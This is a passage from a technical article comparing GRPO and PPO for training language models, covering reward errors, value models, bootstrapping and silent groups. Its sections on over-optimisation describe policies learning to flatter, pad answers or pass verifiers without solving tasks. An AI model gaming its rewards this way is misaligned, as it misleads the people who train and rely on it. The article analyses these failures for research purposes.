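*STAR-GRPO* (2026) compares plain GRPO more directly with a modified version, which used a second model's assessment to judge how reliable each score was. In its experiments, policies trained on rubric scores from the small model GPT-4o-mini were graded by an independent judge. Plain GRPO scored 0.271 and the modified version scored 0.317. Both optimised the same rubric score, so the group comparison in plain GRPO had left avoidable errors in place.

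The problem also occurs in image generation. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes group-relative training runs in which, from about the middle of training, image generators rendered written text more accurately but their scenes became far less rich and varied.

### Which reward errors cancel

There is a sound argument that comparing answers within a group removes some reward errors. Suppose that the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x is

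s(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) + b(x, y)

where r is the true quality, c is an error that affects every answer to the prompt equally, and b is an error that depends on the answer. Subtracting the group's average gives

sᵢ − s̄ = (rᵢ − r̄) + (bᵢ − b̄)

and the shared error c disappears. The same holds for GRPO's full advantage, as *ViRA* (2026) notes, because a shared error does not affect the standard deviation either.

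Shared errors are common in reward models trained on preferences. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that people compare answers to the same prompt, so the data determine only the differences between those answers' scores. A reward model that added 3 points to every answer about cooking, for example, would fit the data just as well. A reward model can therefore score one prompt's answers much higher than another's for no good reason.

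A group average cancels this error exactly from the first step. PPO's value model can cancel it too, but only after learning about the extra 3 points. Until then, every answer about cooking looks 3 points better than expected, and PPO reinforces even the poor ones. Once the value model's predictions for those prompts have risen by 3, the advantages are correct again.

However, the errors that cancel don't cause over-optimisation. An error shared by all the answers in a group adds noise to the updates but, like a baseline, doesn't change their average, so it doesn't favour any answer.

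The harmful part is b. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score in this way, with b including a preference for long-winded or flattering answers. The next table shows GRPO's advantages for four answers to one prompt. The third column shows the advantages when the reward model scores every answer correctly, the fourth when it adds 2 to every score, and the last when it overrates two long answers, adding 0.4 to C and 0.8 to D.

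| Answer | True quality | Advantage, correct scores | Advantage, shared error | Advantage, length error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.34 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −1.41 |
| C (long) | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| D (longest) | 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.41 |

The error shared by all the answers has no effect, but the length error causes GRPO to reinforce only the worst answer. A perfect value model would not prevent this.

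An error in b can also become a shared error as training proceeds. If every answer becomes equally flattering, flattery stops affecting the advantages. By then the policy has learned to flatter, and any answer that doesn't flatter gets a lower score than the rest. Length is a worse problem because answers can usually get even longer, so it can keep affecting the advantages.

Errors unrelated to any particular trait do less damage. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score still raises true quality, but by less than the proxy score rises. When quality and noise have equal variance, true quality rises half as much as the proxy score. True quality falls only if there is some other kind of error.

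Cancelling shared errors may still help in practice by making updates less noisy. Wu and colleagues tested P3O, a method that samples two answers per prompt and learns from the difference between their rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, P3O's answers won 57% of comparisons with PPO's. P3O also uses different clipping and lacks PPO's token-by-token updates, so the cancellation may explain only part of this result.

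The same study shows that cancelling shared errors does not prevent over-optimisation. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), another method that learns from pairs of answers, is equally unaffected by these errors. DPO won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when the reward model scored the answers, but only 45.4% when GPT-4 judged them. It had also moved further from the starting model, and the reward model's scores were less reliable at that distance.

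### Limits on the size of an update

Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits the size of the advantages. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1) in size. For groups of 16, as in R1, the limit is 3.87. Even if a reward model mistakenly gives an answer a million points, the advantage used in the update is therefore at most 3.87.

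As the mistaken answer's reward grows, its advantage still approaches the maximum of +3.87, and those of the other 15 approach −0.26, whether those answers are good or bad. Li and colleagues show that the differences among those 15 shrink towards zero, so the policy learns almost nothing from the group except to imitate the outlier. A verifier leads to the same advantages when only one of the 16 answers is correct, so these values alone are not enough to tell a rare success from a serious scoring error.

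Replacing the mean with a more robust centre, such as the median, does not solve this. Dividing by a spread that includes the outlier again makes the other answers indistinguishable, while dividing by one that ignores it leaves the outlier's advantage without a limit. Li and colleagues compress extreme rewards before rescaling them, which made training more resistant to corrupted rewards in their tests.

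Most reward hacking does not involve such outliers. If a reward model scores padded answers slightly higher, the advantages look ordinary but favor padding in group after group. Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total change over thousands of steps, and rescaling can even enlarge a small difference in scores.

PPO's clipping did little to limit R1's policy updates. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage and kept most settings for the second. With ε at 10, the limits on the probability ratio are −9 and 11, and only the upper one can take effect because the ratio is always positive. DeepSeek found that a smaller ε removed the gradient from many tokens and hurt performance.

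### Removing the learned scorer

GRPO removes the value model, but the policy can still exploit a learned reward model. Only switching to a verifier removes that learned scorer, and the switch protects PPO as much as GRPO. Tülu 3, which used PPO with a value model, had the same protection on its checkable tasks as R1-Zero.

Over-optimisation can also occur without a reward model if human or AI preferences still define the goal. In its usual form, DPO trains directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

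A verifier is safer than a reward model because its rules do not directly reward confidence, politeness or length, but it is still an incomplete measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation, and policies can also learn to pass the check without solving the task. Verifiers also cover a limited range of tasks, which is why DeepSeek needed reward models for R1.

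The evidence therefore suggests that over-optimisation depends mainly on where the reward comes from. It occurred with learned rewards in Gao and colleagues' runs, which had a value model, and in R1, which did not. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards and made large gains on new problems. Using the group average saves memory and removes reward errors shared by all answers to a prompt, without having to learn them. We don't know whether it also makes over-optimisation slightly slower or faster, because these projects differed in their models, data and training length. Finding out would require runs with the same reward model and starting policy, with and without a value model, and an independent measure of quality throughout.

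## When a value model still beats the group average

GRPO saves memory by doing without a value model, but its group average cannot show which part of an answer went wrong. How much that matters depends largely on how many answers each update uses and how long they are. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO, which keeps the value model, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers. With more answers, GRPO usually matched PPO and in some settings did better.

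### Bootstrapping and the λ setting

A verifier gives one reward at the end of an answer, and PPO has to turn it into an advantage for every token. It can use the actual reward or substitute the value model's prediction from slightly later in the answer. This substitution is called *bootstrapping*, and a setting between 0 and 1, λ, controls how much PPO relies on it.

Suppose an answer has three steps and is wrong, so its reward is 0. The value model estimates the chance of success at 0.5 before the first step, 0.9 after it, and 0.1 after the second step, which contains a mistake.

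| Step | Predicted success, before and after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Group average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good) | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.03 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 (mistake) | 0.9 → 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.85 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 → 0 (actual reward) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

At λ = 0, a step's advantage is the change in the value model's prediction, so the good step gets a positive advantage and the mistake a large negative one. At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction just before the step. The good step then gets a negative advantage because the answer failed, but the mistake still gets the largest penalty. With the group average as the baseline, all three steps get the same advantage.

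λ = 0 works well here only because the predictions are right. If the value model missed the mistake and still predicted 0.9 after step 2, that step would get an advantage of 0 and step 3 would get −0.9. More samples do not remove an error like this, so the update is biased. At λ = 1, the predictions serve only as a baseline, so errors in them add noise but no bias.

When λ is below 1, the weight on the actual reward shrinks by a factor of λ for every token between the reward and the token being scored. *VAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, notes that 0.95^100 is about 0.006. At λ = 0.95, the training signal for a token 100 places from the end therefore comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions, and reasoning models write answers many thousands of tokens long.

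PPO's performance depended heavily on λ when DeepSeek compared it with GRPO by training a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but came close to matching it with λ at 1.0. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because PPO needed this tuning as well as extra memory and computation. DeepSeek also argued that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer when the model may later revise what it has written.

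ByteDance got more out of the value model by changing how it was trained. Plain PPO took a 32-billion-parameter model to only 5% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's GRPO had reached 47% from the same base model, and DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, 50%. With seven changes to PPO, *VAPO* reached 60%. The developers then removed the changes one at a time:

- Without training the value model before the policy, the score fell to 11%. Plain PPO had started its value model from a reward model, as InstructGPT and Tülu 3 did, and a reward model tends to score unfinished answers too low.
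- Without a separate setting of λ = 1 for the value model's own training targets, it fell to 33%.
- Without adjusting λ to the length of the answer, it fell to 45%.

The length adjustment sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the number of tokens in the answer and α is a constant. PPO's advantage estimates then extend ahead over roughly a fraction α of the answer, whatever its length. For a 10,000-token answer, ByteDance's α = 0.05 gives λ = 0.998 and a range of about 500 tokens.

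Only part of the 10-point lead over DAPO comes from the value model. Another of the seven changes trained the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and without that change the score was 54%.

### Noise and direction

Wei and colleagues explain the trade-off by comparing each method's updates with the true gradient, the direction an average over unlimited answers would give. They focus on direction because the optimisers used for language models largely rescale the size of an update.

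Two numbers describe a method. Its *alignment*, c, is the cosine of the angle between its average update and the true gradient. An alignment of 1 means that the average update points exactly the right way, and bias lowers it. Its *noise scale*, ν, is the variance of the update from a single answer, divided by the squared length of the average update. When an update averages over B answers, its expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

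c / √(1 + ν/B)

Averaging over B answers divides the variance by B, so the average squared length of the update is 1 + ν/B times that of its noise-free part. The extra length comes from noise in random directions, which divides the cosine by √(1 + ν/B). A larger batch brings ν/B closer to zero but cannot raise the cosine above c.

A value model usually makes the update less noisy (lower ν), but bootstrapping from imperfect predictions makes its expected direction less accurate (lower c). The group average gives a noisier update with little or no error in direction. Including an answer's own reward in the average shortens the expected update without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction somewhat, because it changes how much each prompt counts.

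If PPO has both the lower alignment and the lower noise, and leads at small batches, the two methods have equal cosines at a batch size of

B* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. The next table uses invented values of c and ν to show what happens on either side of this point.

| Answers per update | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 1,000) | PPO, heavy bootstrapping (c = 0.8, ν = 100) | PPO, light bootstrapping (c = 0.95, ν = 300) |
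|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

GRPO matches heavily bootstrapped PPO at 1,500 answers and overtakes lightly bootstrapped PPO at about 6,200. Even at 10,000 answers, the gap between GRPO and lightly bootstrapped PPO is so small that two training runs might well end with the same score.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (a running robot), where about two million attempts gave them a near-exact gradient. They estimated c and ν from large batches and used them to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The median prediction error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. They did not test the explanation this way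 on language models, where other features of training weaken the link between the cosine and progress.

Updates tend to be noisier on longer tasks. Without a baseline, the update from one answer is its reward times a sum with one term per token. Each term averages zero given the text before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the reward stays between 0 and 1, the variance of the update can therefore grow in proportion to the number of tokens. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as attempts lengthened from 5 actions to 200.

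### Where GRPO caught up

In the main comparison, GRPO and PPO used the same training objective and number of answers per update, but computed advantages differently. GRPO sampled up to 16 answers per prompt, while PPO sampled one. Besides the control tasks, Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

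PPO used the length-adjusted λ with three values of α. At the first token of a long answer, the actual reward has a weight of about 0.00005 with α = 0.1, 0.14 with α = 0.5 and 0.51 with α = 1.5. In the table, "GRPO from 256" means GRPO led at 256 answers per update and at every larger size tested. "Tie from 256" means PPO did not lead at 256 or any larger size tested, and the two methods tied at the largest.

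| Task | Against PPO, α = 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping) | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 (light bootstrapping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO from 256 | GRPO from 1,024 | GRPO from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
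| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches to tie with PPO on longer tasks. On mathematics with 4 answers per update, the best of three PPO versions averaged 43.0% across five tests, and GRPO averaged 40.3%. With 1,024 answers per update, GRPO reached 48.3%, heavily bootstrapped PPO reached 46.3%, and the other two PPO versions reached about 48%. Differences of no more than twice their standard error counted as ties, so with three training runs per setting, a small real difference could be missed.

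The gaps were wider on terminal tasks. These are average scores on two sets of test tasks, in per cent:

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO with 512 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 2,048. Every run had 200 updates, so PPO used about 102,000 attempts in total and GRPO about 410,000.

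Each score in this table comes from a single training run. Wei and colleagues tested each trained model eight times, which shows how much its score varies between tests but not how much results would vary between training runs. PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller sizes, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the exact gaps and the size at which GRPO caught up are uncertain.

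PPO's value model was also given information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution to a mathematics problem or the tests for a terminal task. Withholding this information on mathematics problems changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Wei and colleagues did not try withholding it on terminal tasks.

The results help explain why value models did better in earlier papers. ByteDance's run bootstrapped even more heavily than α = 0.1, but it used only 512 answers per update. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used light bootstrapping and 128 answers. Both papers reported large gains over GRPO or its variants, at batch sizes where a value model is likely to help.

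### When the value model is worth its cost

A value model adds computation to every update, but it can reduce the number of attempts needed for training. On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. These figures exclude about 50 GPU-hours spent training the value model beforehand, which several PPO runs shared. Counting all 50 toward a single run would bring PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

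With 2,048 attempts per update, the value model no longer improved the score, and GRPO reached the same level with 18–29% less computation. On mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 answers per update got the highest average of any run and used less computation than any run with a larger batch.

Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on terminal tasks, not counting the separate machines that ran the agent's commands. When each attempt takes more compute to generate, it is worth using more compute to learn from it. Reinforcement learning also accounts for a larger share of total training compute than it used to. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts reinforcement learning at about 5% of pretraining GPU-hours for DeepSeek's R1 and more than 170% for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026.

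### Assigning credit in long agent tasks

A coding agent may run a hundred commands before a test suite checks its work. If the attempt fails because one command deleted a necessary file, GRPO gives that command the same negative advantage as the 99 sensible ones. Averaging over many groups can correct this, but less easily when attempts are long, because each one contains more irrelevant steps and takes more compute to generate.

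A value model's prediction should fall right after the damaging deletion, so later commands have a low baseline and get only a small penalty for the failure. Hou and colleagues found that finer predictions helped. After 400 training steps, a version with a separate advantage for each token scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 87.3% for the better of two versions with one advantage per turn.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, chose PPO for a 122-billion-parameter terminal agent from the Chinese company Tencent, which can take more than 300 turns on a task. They give three reasons:

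1. Hard tasks often produce groups in which every attempt fails and all advantages are zero. In the remaining groups, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage.
2. Repeating each task leaves room for fewer different tasks. T1 trained on 512 attempts per step, each at a different task, whereas groups of eight would have covered only 64 tasks.
3. Training cannot use a group until its slowest attempt finishes. With PPO, Tencent could start 560 attempts and train on the first 512 to finish, although this drops some of the hardest tasks.

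A model trained with GRPO, using the same tasks, reward and hardware as the PPO run, solved 46 of the 89 test tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 after 10 training steps and 46 again after 20. The PPO model solved 50 after 10 steps and reached 64.0%, or about 57 tasks, after 110. This is weak evidence against GRPO, because repeated tests of the same model can differ by about three tasks and the reported GRPO scores stop at step 20. The practical problems with groups are a stronger argument against it.

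T1 set λ to 1, so its value model acted purely as a baseline that changes as the attempt proceeds. Tencent measured its quality by *explained variance*:

1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

R is the actual reward and V is the value model's prediction. A perfect value model scores 1, and a score below zero means that subtracting the predictions adds noise. In an earlier run, the value model had no advance training. Its score started at −33.6 and was below zero for about half of the training steps. After a full pass over about 14,600 other tasks, T1's value model settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

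Improving the value model's predictions did not always improve the policy. When Yang and colleagues improved them in tests on a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, the policy's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the reward had to carry more information, since a value model can't identify partial progress on tasks where every attempt scores zero. T1 therefore got credit for each test it passed, even if it failed the whole task.

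Hou and colleagues sampled one answer at a time during training and used a value model as the baseline. With 128 answers per update, their method scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same rule for discarding outdated tokens. When they replaced the value model with a simpler baseline, the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, the score fell to 79.8%, so the gain depended on the value model and not just on abandoning groups.

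Group comparison can also give separate advantages to individual steps without a value model. *TRCA* (2026) describes a method called GiGPO that finds states that several attempts passed through, then compares what each attempt did next. It can only give these step-level advantages where attempts share a state.

### What open projects use in late 2026

Group averages remain the usual choice. *Unlocking the Critic* (September 2026) says the standard way to train reasoning models is to replace PPO's value model with a baseline computed from several answers. DeepSeek trained V4's specialist versions with GRPO. Lambert lists MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra among other models that combine specialists.

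Some developers of long-running agents have gone back to value models. The Chinese company Z.ai used Hou and colleagues' method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. According to the article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, earlier GLM models used GRPO. Z.ai switched because it had to divide GLM-5.2's long attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average.

Other projects combine group sampling with a value model. *JustRL II base model* (Pan, Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a small reasoning model trained on groups of eight answers of up to 128,000 tokens each. The training keeps GRPO's group sampling but computes advantages with a value model. The developers, the MiniCPM RL Team, had seen performance improve and then decline in long training runs. They blamed the decline partly on the coarse group average and partly on faulty training data. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun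 and colleagues) instead combines the average reward of a few answers with the prediction of a value model trained in advance, so no value model has to be trained alongside the policy.

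## How much one group of answers can teach

PPO can learn from a single answer, but GRPO learns from a group of answers only if their rewards differ. With a verifier that awards 1 or 0, the group must contain both right and wrong answers. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) worked out how much such a group contributes to training. Of the two GRPO variants in the title, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all the same. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times each.

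### The update from one group

Suppose that k of a group's G answers are right. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation is

σ = √( k(G − k) ) / G

Each right answer gets an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong one gets −k/(Gσ). GRPO multiplies each advantage by that answer's direction, ∇ log π(y | x), and averages over the group. If s₊ is the average direction of the right answers and s₋ that of the wrong ones, the update is

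(1/G) [ k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · s₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · s₋ ] = k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s₊ − s₋) = σ (s₊ − s₋)

The last step holds because k(G − k)/G² equals σ². The policy therefore moves away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones, by an amount proportional to the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the multiplier would be σ². For groups of eight, the two multipliers are:

| Right answers out of 8 | With division (σ) | Without division (σ²) |
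|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, but in a language model the size also depends on how far apart s₊ and s₋ are, which differs between prompts. The squared advantages in any mixed group add up to G, so if every answer's direction is equally noisy, every mixed group adds the same amount of noise to the update. A group with one right answer then provides two-thirds of the signal of an evenly split group and the same amount of noise.

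### What the division changes

Apart from a constant factor, subtracting the group mean gives the same advantages as RLOO:

rᵢ − mean = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − average of the other rewards)

If GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, every advantage in a group of eight is 7/8 of the RLOO value, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. Both methods then train the model to raise its average success rate p.

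To see what the division does, let d₊ and d₋ be the average directions of right and wrong answers over unlimited samples. Only right answers earn a reward, so the gradient of the success rate is ∇p = p d₊. The directions of all answers average zero, so p d₊ + (1 − p) d₋ = 0. Together these give

∇p = p(1 − p)(d₊ − d₋)

In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), and GRPO's update approaches

√(p(1 − p)) · (d₊ − d₋) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p )

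For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the average of 2 arcsin √p GRPO's training objective. Researchers already knew this result, and Bay and Yearick add the exact formula for a group of any size.

Both targets are highest when the policy always solves every problem, but they give different weight to partial progress. Raising a success rate p from 50% to 55% increases 2 arcsin √p by 0.10, while raising it from 5% to 10% increases it by 0.19. The weight on a small improvement, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

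Bay and Yearick estimated how dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards affects training on Big-Math, assuming that right and wrong answers are equally far apart on every prompt. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 24.7% of the total update, up from 13.9% without the division. Problems with success rates between 40% and 60% contribute 17.5%, down from 22.8%. The shift is smaller in ordinary groups, because very easy and very hard problems often produce no update. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised the share from these problems only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

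### Silent groups

A *silent group* is one whose answers all receive the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G answers are all right or all wrong is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
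| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

With groups of eight, more than half are silent once the success rate falls below about 8% or rises above about 92%.

Across Big-Math, the formula predicts that 59% of groups of four would be silent, 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. When groups of eight were drawn directly from the 64 recorded attempts, 43% were silent. The Llama model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick conclude that these 11.2% would stay silent at any group size. That figure is probably too high, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts.

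Silent groups are also common in real training runs. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained six models on 500 problems of medium difficulty, with eight answers per group. On average, 28% of groups were silent for the largest model (14 billion parameters) and 45% for the smallest (0.5 billion). *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned for too long before reinforcement learning, reports that 85% of groups were silent at the worst point of training.

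The share of silent groups can rise because training is working. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems with starting difficulties drawn from Big-Math, and the share moved towards 100% as the policy mastered the problems. *What Broke & Why* recommends recording the share from the first step, because learning can stop while the usual charts still look healthy. A silent group may still affect the policy if training uses a KL penalty. *ExTra* (2026) notes that only the penalty is then left in the group's update, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

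He and colleagues also tested whether the share of silent groups predicts how well training will go. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the average share over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy on MATH problems. This does not show that silent groups caused the low scores, because small models produce more silent groups and would also score lower for other reasons.

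### How large a group should be

Bay and Yearick calculated how many answers GRPO needs before its average update reaches a given fraction of the update from an unlimited group:

| Success rate | Answers for 90% | Answers for 95% | Answers for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

A group needs roughly 1/(8εp(1 − p)) answers to come within a fraction ε of the full update, where p is the problem's success rate. The formula is most accurate for large groups and underestimates the number needed for very easy or very hard problems. With groups of eight, a problem with a 50% success rate gets 93% of its full update, while one with a 5% success rate gets 54%.

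These figures measure how closely a finite group follows GRPO's large-group target, and they depend on dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, a group of eight gives 7/8 of its full update however hard the problem is. The table also doesn't show how best to use a limited number of samples, because the 69 answers used on one hard problem could instead have provided groups of eight for eight other problems.

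The simulation suggests that the extra weight on the extremes can help with hard problems. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the policy solved the hardest quarter of the problems 99% of the time when training divided by σ and 88% of the time when it didn't. Because σ never exceeds 0.5, dividing by it also makes every update at least twice as large, which may explain some of the difference. Each simulated problem had its own parameter, so progress on one could not help or harm another, as it can in a language model.

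### Whether the group average is biased

In January 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that GRPO's advantages are systematically wrong. They compared each answer's reward minus the group's mean reward with its reward minus the problem's true success rate. They found that GRPO's advantage is, on average, too low for problems with success rates below 50% and too high for those above. This seems to conflict with the result that subtracting the group mean is equivalent to the unbiased RLOO method.

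The two results average over different groups. Yang and colleagues leave out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, since those do not update the policy. A mixed group of eight has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the mean of a mixed group is therefore always above the true success rate, which makes every advantage too low.

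The next table shows what happens at this success rate when the silent groups are counted too.

| | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Chance of being in a mixed group | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.95 | +0.83 | almost 100% | +0.83 |
| Wrong answer | −0.05 | −0.145 | 30% | −0.044 |

In mixed groups, wrong answers get almost three times the penalty they should. But 70% of wrong answers are in groups where every answer is wrong, and these get no penalty, so the average advantage of a wrong answer is −0.044. Both figures in the last column are 7/8 of the true advantage, which is the constant factor between GRPO and RLOO. Training draws both kinds of group, so the average update points in the right direction. The revised version of the paper acknowledges that the group mean is unbiased over all groups and limits its claim to mixed groups.

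Discarding silent groups does not necessarily bring the bias back. If training replaces them with mixed groups from other randomly chosen prompts, each prompt keeps its relative influence. The average update only gets larger, by a factor of 1.8 if 44% of groups were silent. Resampling the same prompt until it gives a mixed group, however, would triple the influence of a prompt with a 5% success rate and hardly affect one at 50%.

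Yang and colleagues proposed a correction that tracks the policy's recent overall success rate. If a group does worse than that rate, the method enlarges the advantages of its right answers and shrinks the penalties on its wrong ones. For groups that do better, it does the reverse. Adding the correction to GRPO raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

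These gains do not show that the original advantages were biased, because the correction also changes how much each prompt counts. On any one prompt, d₊ and d₋ point in opposite directions, since p d₊ + (1 − p) d₋ = 0. Rewarding right answers more and penalising wrong ones less therefore both act along the same line, and only the size of the average push changes. (This assumes fresh samples and no averaging over answer length.)

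If the recent success rate is 50%, the correction makes problems with success rates of 5% and 95% count about a third more than those at 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation has a similar effect. The extra weight may be useful, but it moves training away from maximising the average success rate.

### Remedies for silent groups

Silent groups use up samples without teaching the policy anything about the task. DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and generates replacements. A method by He and colleagues keeps them and adds invented rewards when calculating the mean and standard deviation. If all eight answers are right, adding one reward of 0.5 gives each real answer an advantage of +0.35. If all eight are wrong, adding one reward of 0.1 gives each −0.35. The method adds more invented rewards when silent groups are common. When 40% of groups are silent, it adds six, which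 brings the advantages to about ±0.73.

The method does not uncover any difference between the answers in a silent group. It pushes all of them up or down together, which gives more influence to prompts that often produce such groups. He and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the update and argue that a biased update is better than none. They compared the options by training a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 steps:

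| Treatment of silent groups | GSM8K | MATH | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.3% | 60.8% | none |
| Plain GRPO | 65.3% | 65.0% | 1.0× |
| Discard | 66.2% | 67.1% | 1.0× |
| Discard and replace | 65.8% | 68.3% | 1.8× |
| Add invented rewards | 69.7% | 74.1% | 1.0× |

Invented rewards gave the best results of any training method, but every method left the model much worse on GSM8K than before training. Something in the set-up therefore harmed the model, and the methods might rank differently in a training run without that problem.

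A simpler remedy drops the group comparison and gives every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1. This is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.5, multiplied by two. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tested it against GRPO without the division. With groups of four, 69% of the groups in one GRPO run gave no training signal, and GRPO ended only 2.9 points above the untrained model. The fixed rule scored 45.4 points higher than GRPO. With groups of eight, the fixed rule scored 85.8% and GRPO scored 81.7%.

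Silent groups alone may not explain the large gap between the two methods with groups of four. Their average updates point in the same direction, but at that group size the fixed rule's is 2.7 times as large. The fixed rule's advantages are also noisier on very easy and very hard problems, where its baseline of 0.5 is far from the expected reward.

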